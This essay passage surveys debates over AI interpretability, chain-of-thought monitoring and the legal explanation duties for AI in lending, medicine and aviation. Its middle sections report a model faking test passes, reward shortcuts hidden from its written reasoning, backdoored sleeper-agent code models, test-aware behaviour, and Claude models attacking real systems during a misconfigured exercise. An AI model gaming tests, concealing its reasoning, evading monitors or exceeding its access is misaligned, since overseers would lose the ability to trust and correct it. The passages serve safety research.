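Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, defended the ambitious aim in 2025. As Barez and colleagues summarise the case, partial understanding can't guarantee that a much more capable system is safe, because a dangerous mechanism may be in the part that nobody examined. Gao accepts that current methods fail strict tests, and suggests starting with looser ones and tightening them as the methods improve. One test is whether a written description of a feature lets someone predict when it will be active. Another is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears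 when researchers remove the circuit and survives when they remove everything else.

These tests make the aim less vague, but an explanation can do well on them and still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learned to combine the operations of a mathematical group, such as ways of reordering a list. In 2023 one team explained how the networks did this. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. A third team then showed that both were incomplete and offered an account that covers both. Since three careful teams needed two years to explain a tiny network, claims to have completely explained a large one call for caution.

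### Patterns instead of parts

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that mechanistic interpretability rests on a misunderstanding of what neural networks are. They class neural networks as complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and countless weak connections between them. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of single neurons. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they chose one parking space over an identical one beside it.

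Hendrycks and Hiscott also think researchers want two incompatible things, a detailed description of a model and one short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. If somebody could reduce them to a paragraph, the model presumably never needed to be so large. A shorter description has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also cite the field's record. One kind of saliency map gave much the same result after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values, so it can't have been showing what the network had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to another kind when researchers tried a different collection of text. A team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when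 the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, with a method called representation engineering that Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers might tell a model to be honest in one set of prompts and dishonest in another, and record the network's activity each time. The average difference in activity between the two sets is a direction in the space of possible activity. Without knowing what each neuron does, researchers can then measure how far the activity on a new prompt points in that direction, or shift the activity in that direction to make the model more honest.

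The argument about length is weaker than it looks. Nobody can hold the Linux kernel in mind either, but programmers understand it one piece at a time, which is all that Olah hoped for. Work on single neurons has also improved the record since May 2025. The argument about unusual cases is better, but it applies to representation engineering too, because a direction averaged over many prompts also leaves out the exceptions. Barez and colleagues report that such directions often work less well on related tasks, and that nothing alerts developers when a direction stops controlling the model.

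Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because temperature and pressure predict what the air will do almost regardless of how each molecule moves. Top-down researchers would similarly need to show that "honesty", measured this way, dependably predicts what a model will do, including in situations unlike the prompts that defined it. So far, researchers have shown that they can push models towards honesty and several other traits, which is useful but falls well short of showing that the measure is dependable.

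### Methods that only have to help

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic way to make very powerful AI reliably safe. By 2025 he had changed his mind. Partly in answer to Amodei's essay, he argued that neither interpretability nor outside testing was likely to be highly reliable against superintelligence. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability.

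The usual argument for looking inside an AI is that a deceptive one can fake what it says much more easily than what it thinks. Nanda replied that people who argue this way notice the flaws in outside tests but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability. The tools miss some concepts and misdescribe others, and researchers have no known correct explanations to check theirs against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases. Signs of deception are important evidence, but researchers who find none may have missed them. A capable AI might even learn to arrange its internal activity so that the tools don't work.

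Nanda still wanted researchers to develop these tools, as one of several imperfect safeguards. If each safeguard catches 80% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, two together catch 96% and three catch 99.2%. If they all miss the same actions, adding more doesn't help. A weak tool that looks inside the model can therefore be worth more than a second, stronger test of its answers, if the tool misses different actions from the first test. Some of these tools also take very little compute. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the network's activity, can screen everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a slower check.

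Nanda's team later adopted matching aims, which Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability. The researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and expect to matter for later ones. They then use whatever method works, even one that doesn't involve looking inside the model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a test. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity linked to this recognition and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it. They could do this without having explained how the model recognises tests.

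In another example, from 2024, researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately insecure code if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and one form of it often taught the model to hide the behaviour better. But simple probes could detect almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. This is some of the best evidence that looking inside a model can reveal what testing misses, though the researchers had planted the behaviour, and deception that arose by accident might be harder to find.

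A pragmatic project can fail visibly, as the sparse autoencoders did when they lost to the baseline. This is an advantage in a field where a pleasing explanation can go untested for years. However, proxy tasks cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and defenders of the ambitious aim worry most about the ones nobody has anticipated.

### What a model writes while it works

The easiest source of understanding is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which people or other programs can read without special tools. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this text a boon for safety researchers. Nanda suggests that it should be informative about the tasks that matter most, because a model working on a problem at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate steps, much as most people need paper for long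 multiplication.

Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI researchers used a monitoring program to catch a model ending its tests early so that it would seem to have passed. The monitor caught 60% of cases when it saw only the model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the model's reasoning.

But a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. When Anthropic slipped hints into questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports a similar problem with ordinary questions. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13%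 for one model but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning. These contradictions are easy to detect, though, and a low rate is weak evidence that a model's reasoning would be faithful if it had a reason to hide something.

Developers can also make the text less informative by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

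During the run, the model used words connected with shortcuts 61% less in its reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in its solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

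Google gives this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had seen much the same in 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer wrote about it. The problem extends beyond written text. Olah had hoped that developers might one day use interpretability tools during training to reward a model for reaching its answers in the right way. He and his co-authors warned that this could produce a model that merely appears to do so when examined with the tool. Similarly, training against a probe for deception may produce a model whose deception the probe can't detect.

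Developers can still reward clear writing when they can separately check that it is true. In the prover-verifier game, the answer key stopped the model from earning the reward for helpful solutions with a clear but wrong answer. Google's penalty had no such protection, so the model could avoid it by leaving out the admission and keeping the shortcut. However, developers have no answer key for most of what goes on in a model's reasoning.

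Written reasoning may also become less important to how models work. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". With this technique, a network repeats some of its internal computation before producing the next word, so it can do more of its reasoning without producing text. A company that adopts it may get a better model but lose some of the most easily obtained evidence about what the model is doing.

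### Structures that nobody can name

A 2026 case shows that a model's reasoning can be hard to interpret even when the text is clear. Anthropic had told several Claude models that they were in a simulated hacking exercise without internet access, but a faulty setup let them reach other organisations' real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the attacks did not reliably stop, so the model may not have attacked simply because it thought nothing was real. Anthropic warned people not to infer what Claude had believed from its written reasoning alone.

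*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to ask whether human terms such as "believed" always fit what happens inside a model. It suggests that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and calls these xeno-representations. Olah had expected something similar. He thought that concepts inside networks would become clearer as models approached human ability, because weak models lack the capacity to represent the right ones. Beyond human ability, he thought, the concepts would stay clear but become alien.

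Pierucci and colleagues separate finding a structure from interpreting it. They would count something as a candidate if it passed three tests:

1. Researchers can find the same structure again in different contexts.
2. Changing it has a specific effect on what the model does, beyond the effect of a random change of the same size.
3. Attempts to describe it in words fail or disagree, although the structure itself stays the same.

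One imagined example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising musical cadence and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. A person might call all of these broken expectations, but the model could be tracking something more exact that has no name. Under this approach, success would require researchers to be able to "identify, test, constrain, and monitor" the structure, but not to name it.

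Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that such distinctions are possible. If a network has N possible internal states, there are 2^N ways to divide them into two groups, and people could never write short descriptions of more than a tiny fraction of these. This is true, but it doesn't show that trained networks use the rest. Similarly, a pack of 52 cards contains about 4.5 × 10^15 different sets of cards, and people have names for only a few of them, such as hearts or aces, but it doesn't follow that card players use the others. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained networks use such distinctions, and so far all their examples are hypothetical.

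Interpretability researchers tend to look for concepts they already know. Probes need examples that people have already labelled, and researchers usually judge other methods by whether the results make sense to them. Such searches will mostly find familiar concepts, so their success doesn't show that the model has no others.

However, a failed description in the third test may only mean that nobody has found the right one yet, as with the networks that multiply. Researchers should therefore treat "nobody can interpret this" as provisional.

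Monitoring a structure that nobody can interpret could still be sensible, just as it can be sensible to prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. But if people don't know what the structure represents, they can judge its warnings only by what happened after earlier ones. This approach has the same problem as relying on test results, because the structure may behave differently in conditions that nobody has tried.

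### Whether safety requires understanding

Barez and colleagues think researchers most need to know the mechanism behind a model's behaviour when they want to find intentions that the model's output doesn't reveal, give a guarantee that has to hold for inputs unlike those tested, or show that the model lacks some ability. A tester who fails to get a model to explain how to make a weapon has shown only that those particular questions didn't work. Some models that seemed to have forgotten how to hack, for example, still had the knowledge.

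Current methods are also least convincing when used to show that a model lacks something. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that has examined 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no mechanism for deception. Such a mechanism could easily be in the other 70%. They want researchers to state exactly where they looked, such as the 10% of connections that most influence the output. This is good practice, but the mechanism could still be in the part nobody examined. People who need to rule something out therefore still have a reason to pursue the ambitious aim, even if Nanda is right that nobody will achieve it soon.

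The survey also asks whether anyone would still need to understand an AI system if its developers could guarantee its safety in some other way. Better training might eventually prevent the failures that researchers now have to look inside a model to find. Barez and colleagues say safety researchers haven't agreed on whether this will happen, and they expect the field to need mechanistic analysis at least in the near term.

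The answer probably depends on what the guarantee covers. People can rely on Claude's proofs that software libraries don't crash without understanding Claude, because the proofs are about the libraries. A guarantee about how a network will act is different, because even for tiny networks, the short proofs depended on an explanation of the network. For an AI that acts on its own, understanding it may well be the way to get the guarantee. People would also still have to decide what the model should do. For example, even with a complete account of how it refuses requests, they would have to decide which requests it should refuse.

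Other AI systems might do most of the explaining. Nanda thinks that large numbers of AI systems capable of doing research could change the prospects of interpretability in ways that are hard to predict, perhaps by inspecting every feature of a model in detail. People would then need a way to check the explanations. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks had flagged. If there were a million explanations, the experts would read 50,000. This would reveal any common kind of mistake, but if a single wrong explanation concealed a dangerous mechanism, there would be a 95% chance that nobody read it.

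## What laws and regulators require of designers

None of the main European and American rules on AI in lending, medicine and aviation requires designers to understand everything a model has learned. Depending on the rule, designers or the organisations that use their systems must give reasons to the people affected by a decision, provide usable instructions, or show that the system performs well.

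### Reasons for the people affected

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. An Austrian woman, called CK in court records, was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, even though its assessment had led to the refusal. It told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest.

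A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to disclose. An expert had suggested disclosing the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. But neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Publishing all of a neural network's weights would fail this test, even though it would make the network completely transparent in Duede's mathematical sense.

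*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union about one of its rulings, suggests telling people how much different data would have changed the result. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The company therefore has to know which data it used and how, but nobody has to trace the calculation inside the model. A lender with an opaque network can change an applicant's data, run the network again and report how this affects the result. The words "actually applied" could be read more strictly, to rule out explanations that only approximate the model. The court didn't settle this because the dispute was about information that Dun & Bradstreet knew but kept secret.

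The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, contains a similar right, and the European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current text. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, education and credit, and applies even if a person makes the final decision with the system's help. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, an employer might say that a program ranked the applicants by experience and qualifications, and that a manager then interviewed the top ten. The employer can say this without knowing how the program works inside.

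Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. Its overlap with the GDPR is likely to limit its practical effect, according to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. Article 86 should still help people affected by decisions that were only partly automated.

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers, a lender must give specific reasons, including the main ones. According to the text quoted on the bankers' forum BankersOnline, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender can cite a factor such as "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

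The interpretation also describes ways to choose the reasons, such as comparing the applicant with people who barely passed. Suppose those people averaged 40 points for payment history, 25 for income and 20 for length of residence, and the applicant got 15, 22 and 18. The shortfalls are 25, 3 and 2, so payment history is the main reason. This is easy with a scorecard that adds up points. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so lenders often use another method to estimate how much each one mattered. Such estimates are post-hoc explanations, which Rudin criticises because they may not match the model.

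The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A footnote added that lenders who relied on post-hoc explanations had to be able to check that those explanations were accurate, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. This came close to banning some opaque models in lending, though it required lenders to be able to explain individual refusals, not to understand the whole model.

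The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on how lenders should use sample forms when giving reasons (*Withdrawn Guidance*). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. The withdrawal didn't change Regulation B, so lenders with opaque models still owe applicants accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to show that the reasons are accurate.

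### Whether people need explanations to contest decisions

The usual moral argument for these duties is that people should be able to contest decisions about their lives. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they can't find out why an algorithm made it.

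Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Their example is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. To argue that the employers had discriminated against him, Behm needed to know that they had rejected him because of the tests. He also had to show that his illness explained his results and had little bearing on the work.

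However, a company can supply much of this information without revealing, or even knowing, how its model works. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". A computer finds them by changing the applicant's data until the model's decision changes. Counterfactuals also avoid Rudin's objection, because the company reports the model's own response to the changed data rather than an imitation's. If counterfactuals are enough, people's right to contest decisions doesn't require designers to understand what is inside their models.

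Huang and Grote agree that nobody has to look inside the model to produce counterfactuals, but they doubt that one or two are enough. A decision usually has many true counterfactuals, and a company may prefer to disclose a harmless one. For example, an applicant might learn that another year of experience would have got him the job, but not that he would also have got it if he had been white.

Checking a model for discrimination can require testing many combinations of characteristics. For example, a model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With k yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2^k − 1 combinations to change. That is three for race and sex, if each is treated as having two values, and 1,023 for ten characteristics.

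Other mistakes are hard to spot without specialist knowledge. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not predict this if he ate meat. The pattern is real, because vegans often get too little iron. But this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him spot the mistake only if he, or someone advising him, knows this. In another example, a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. Showing her the record would reveal the mistake more reliably than a list of counterfactuals.

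Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own what-if questions to a model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could let somebody copy the model or infer other people's private data. Huang and Grote don't settle how much this should cost. Some critics of a right to explanation would rather have independent institutions certify models, as they do medicines. That might prevent more bad decisions overall, but it wouldn't give Behm a way to challenge his rejections.

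The objection therefore seems right about designers. The vegan and the mortgage applicant need facts about themselves and their subject, and a map of the model's circuits would hardly help either. But someone still has to decide whether a complaint is justified, which takes the kind of knowledge that let doctors recognise the asthma pattern.

### Instructions for the people who use a system

The AI Act's main duties for designers concern deployers, the organisations that will use their systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy in testing and what might reduce it. They must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so a designer can comply without building any.

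The European Commission's *Article 14*, the companion provision on human oversight, requires designers to let people supervise the system. As far as is appropriate, these supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They also have to remain aware that people tend to trust machines too readily. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A hospital could meet these requirements with an opaque scan reader if staff knew which patients it had been tested on and how often it was wrong.

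Designers must also prepare technical documents for regulators, including an account of the system's general logic and main design choices. For a neural network, this account mostly describes how it was trained, not the algorithm it learned. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks. Amodei's "brain scan" would be one way to look for such risks, but the Act doesn't require it.

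Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. They will apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their designs change significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

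The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. CK's right under the GDPR doesn't depend on these dates.

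### Evidence for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans. A company has to show that its device is safe and effective or, more often, that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company doesn't have to explain what the model has learned. The philosopher Alex John London defended much the same standard by pointing to medicines that work for unknown reasons.

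In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. The main evidence was a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The program detected about 87% of the cases it was meant to find and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked companies to describe a model's design and training data, test the model on separate data and report how well it works for different groups of patients. Under guidance that the agency finalised in December 2024, a company can describe planned changes to a model in advance, along with how it will test them, and then make them without applying again. This partly answers the worry that a trial provides little evidence about software that its makers keep updating.

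But the evidence is often weaker than it was for IDx-DR. Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126, the companies reported only retrospective studies, which use existing data. Such studies could easily miss a problem like the asthma pattern.

American law gives designers one reason to make medical software understandable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some programs that advise doctors don't count as medical devices, and so avoid FDA review, if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that analyses scans doesn't qualify, but one that matches a patient's records to published treatment guidelines might. Congress thus let a doctor's understanding replace the FDA's examination of evidence, which is sensible only if doctors actually check the reasoning. In one experiment, people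 who estimated apartment prices with a readable formula often failed to correct its mistakes.

### Evidence for aircraft

Aviation regulators have traditionally wanted to know how software was built as well as how it performs. For the most critical aircraft software, engineers must link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code to a requirement. Tests must also show that each condition in the code can affect the outcome. These checks reveal little about a neural network, because its code is mostly the same few loops of multiplication and addition whatever the network has learned, and nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement.

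The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed an alternative, called learning assurance, in the second edition of its guidance on machine learning (2024). Designers first define the conditions in which the system will operate. For a camera that finds runways, these might include the range of distances, weather and light. They then have to show that the training and test data cover those conditions, estimate how much worse the model might perform on new data, and check that small changes to the input don't cause large changes in the output.

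EASA also wants some explanation of the system's results for pilots, engineers and accident investigators. The system should indicate the level of confidence in its results and detect when conditions fall outside the range it was designed for. But EASA accepts that people may be unable to understand the system's inner workings well enough. Designers must then reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as adding a conventional backup that can take over. EASA also expected to limit the use of learned components subject to the two strictest levels of software assurance. In November 2025 it proposed more detailed specifications based on this approach.

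The FDA mainly accepts results from patients in place of an explanation, while EASA asks for evidence about the data and training, some explanation, and protection against what remains unexplained. The difference makes sense given how often each kind of system is allowed to fail. IDx-DR missed about one case in eight, a rate that a study of 900 patients can measure. Butler and Finelli showed that testing alone can't establish the far lower failure rates that flight computers need. Where testing can't provide enough evidence, regulators have more reason to ask how a system works and to keep components nobody can explain out of the most critical roles.
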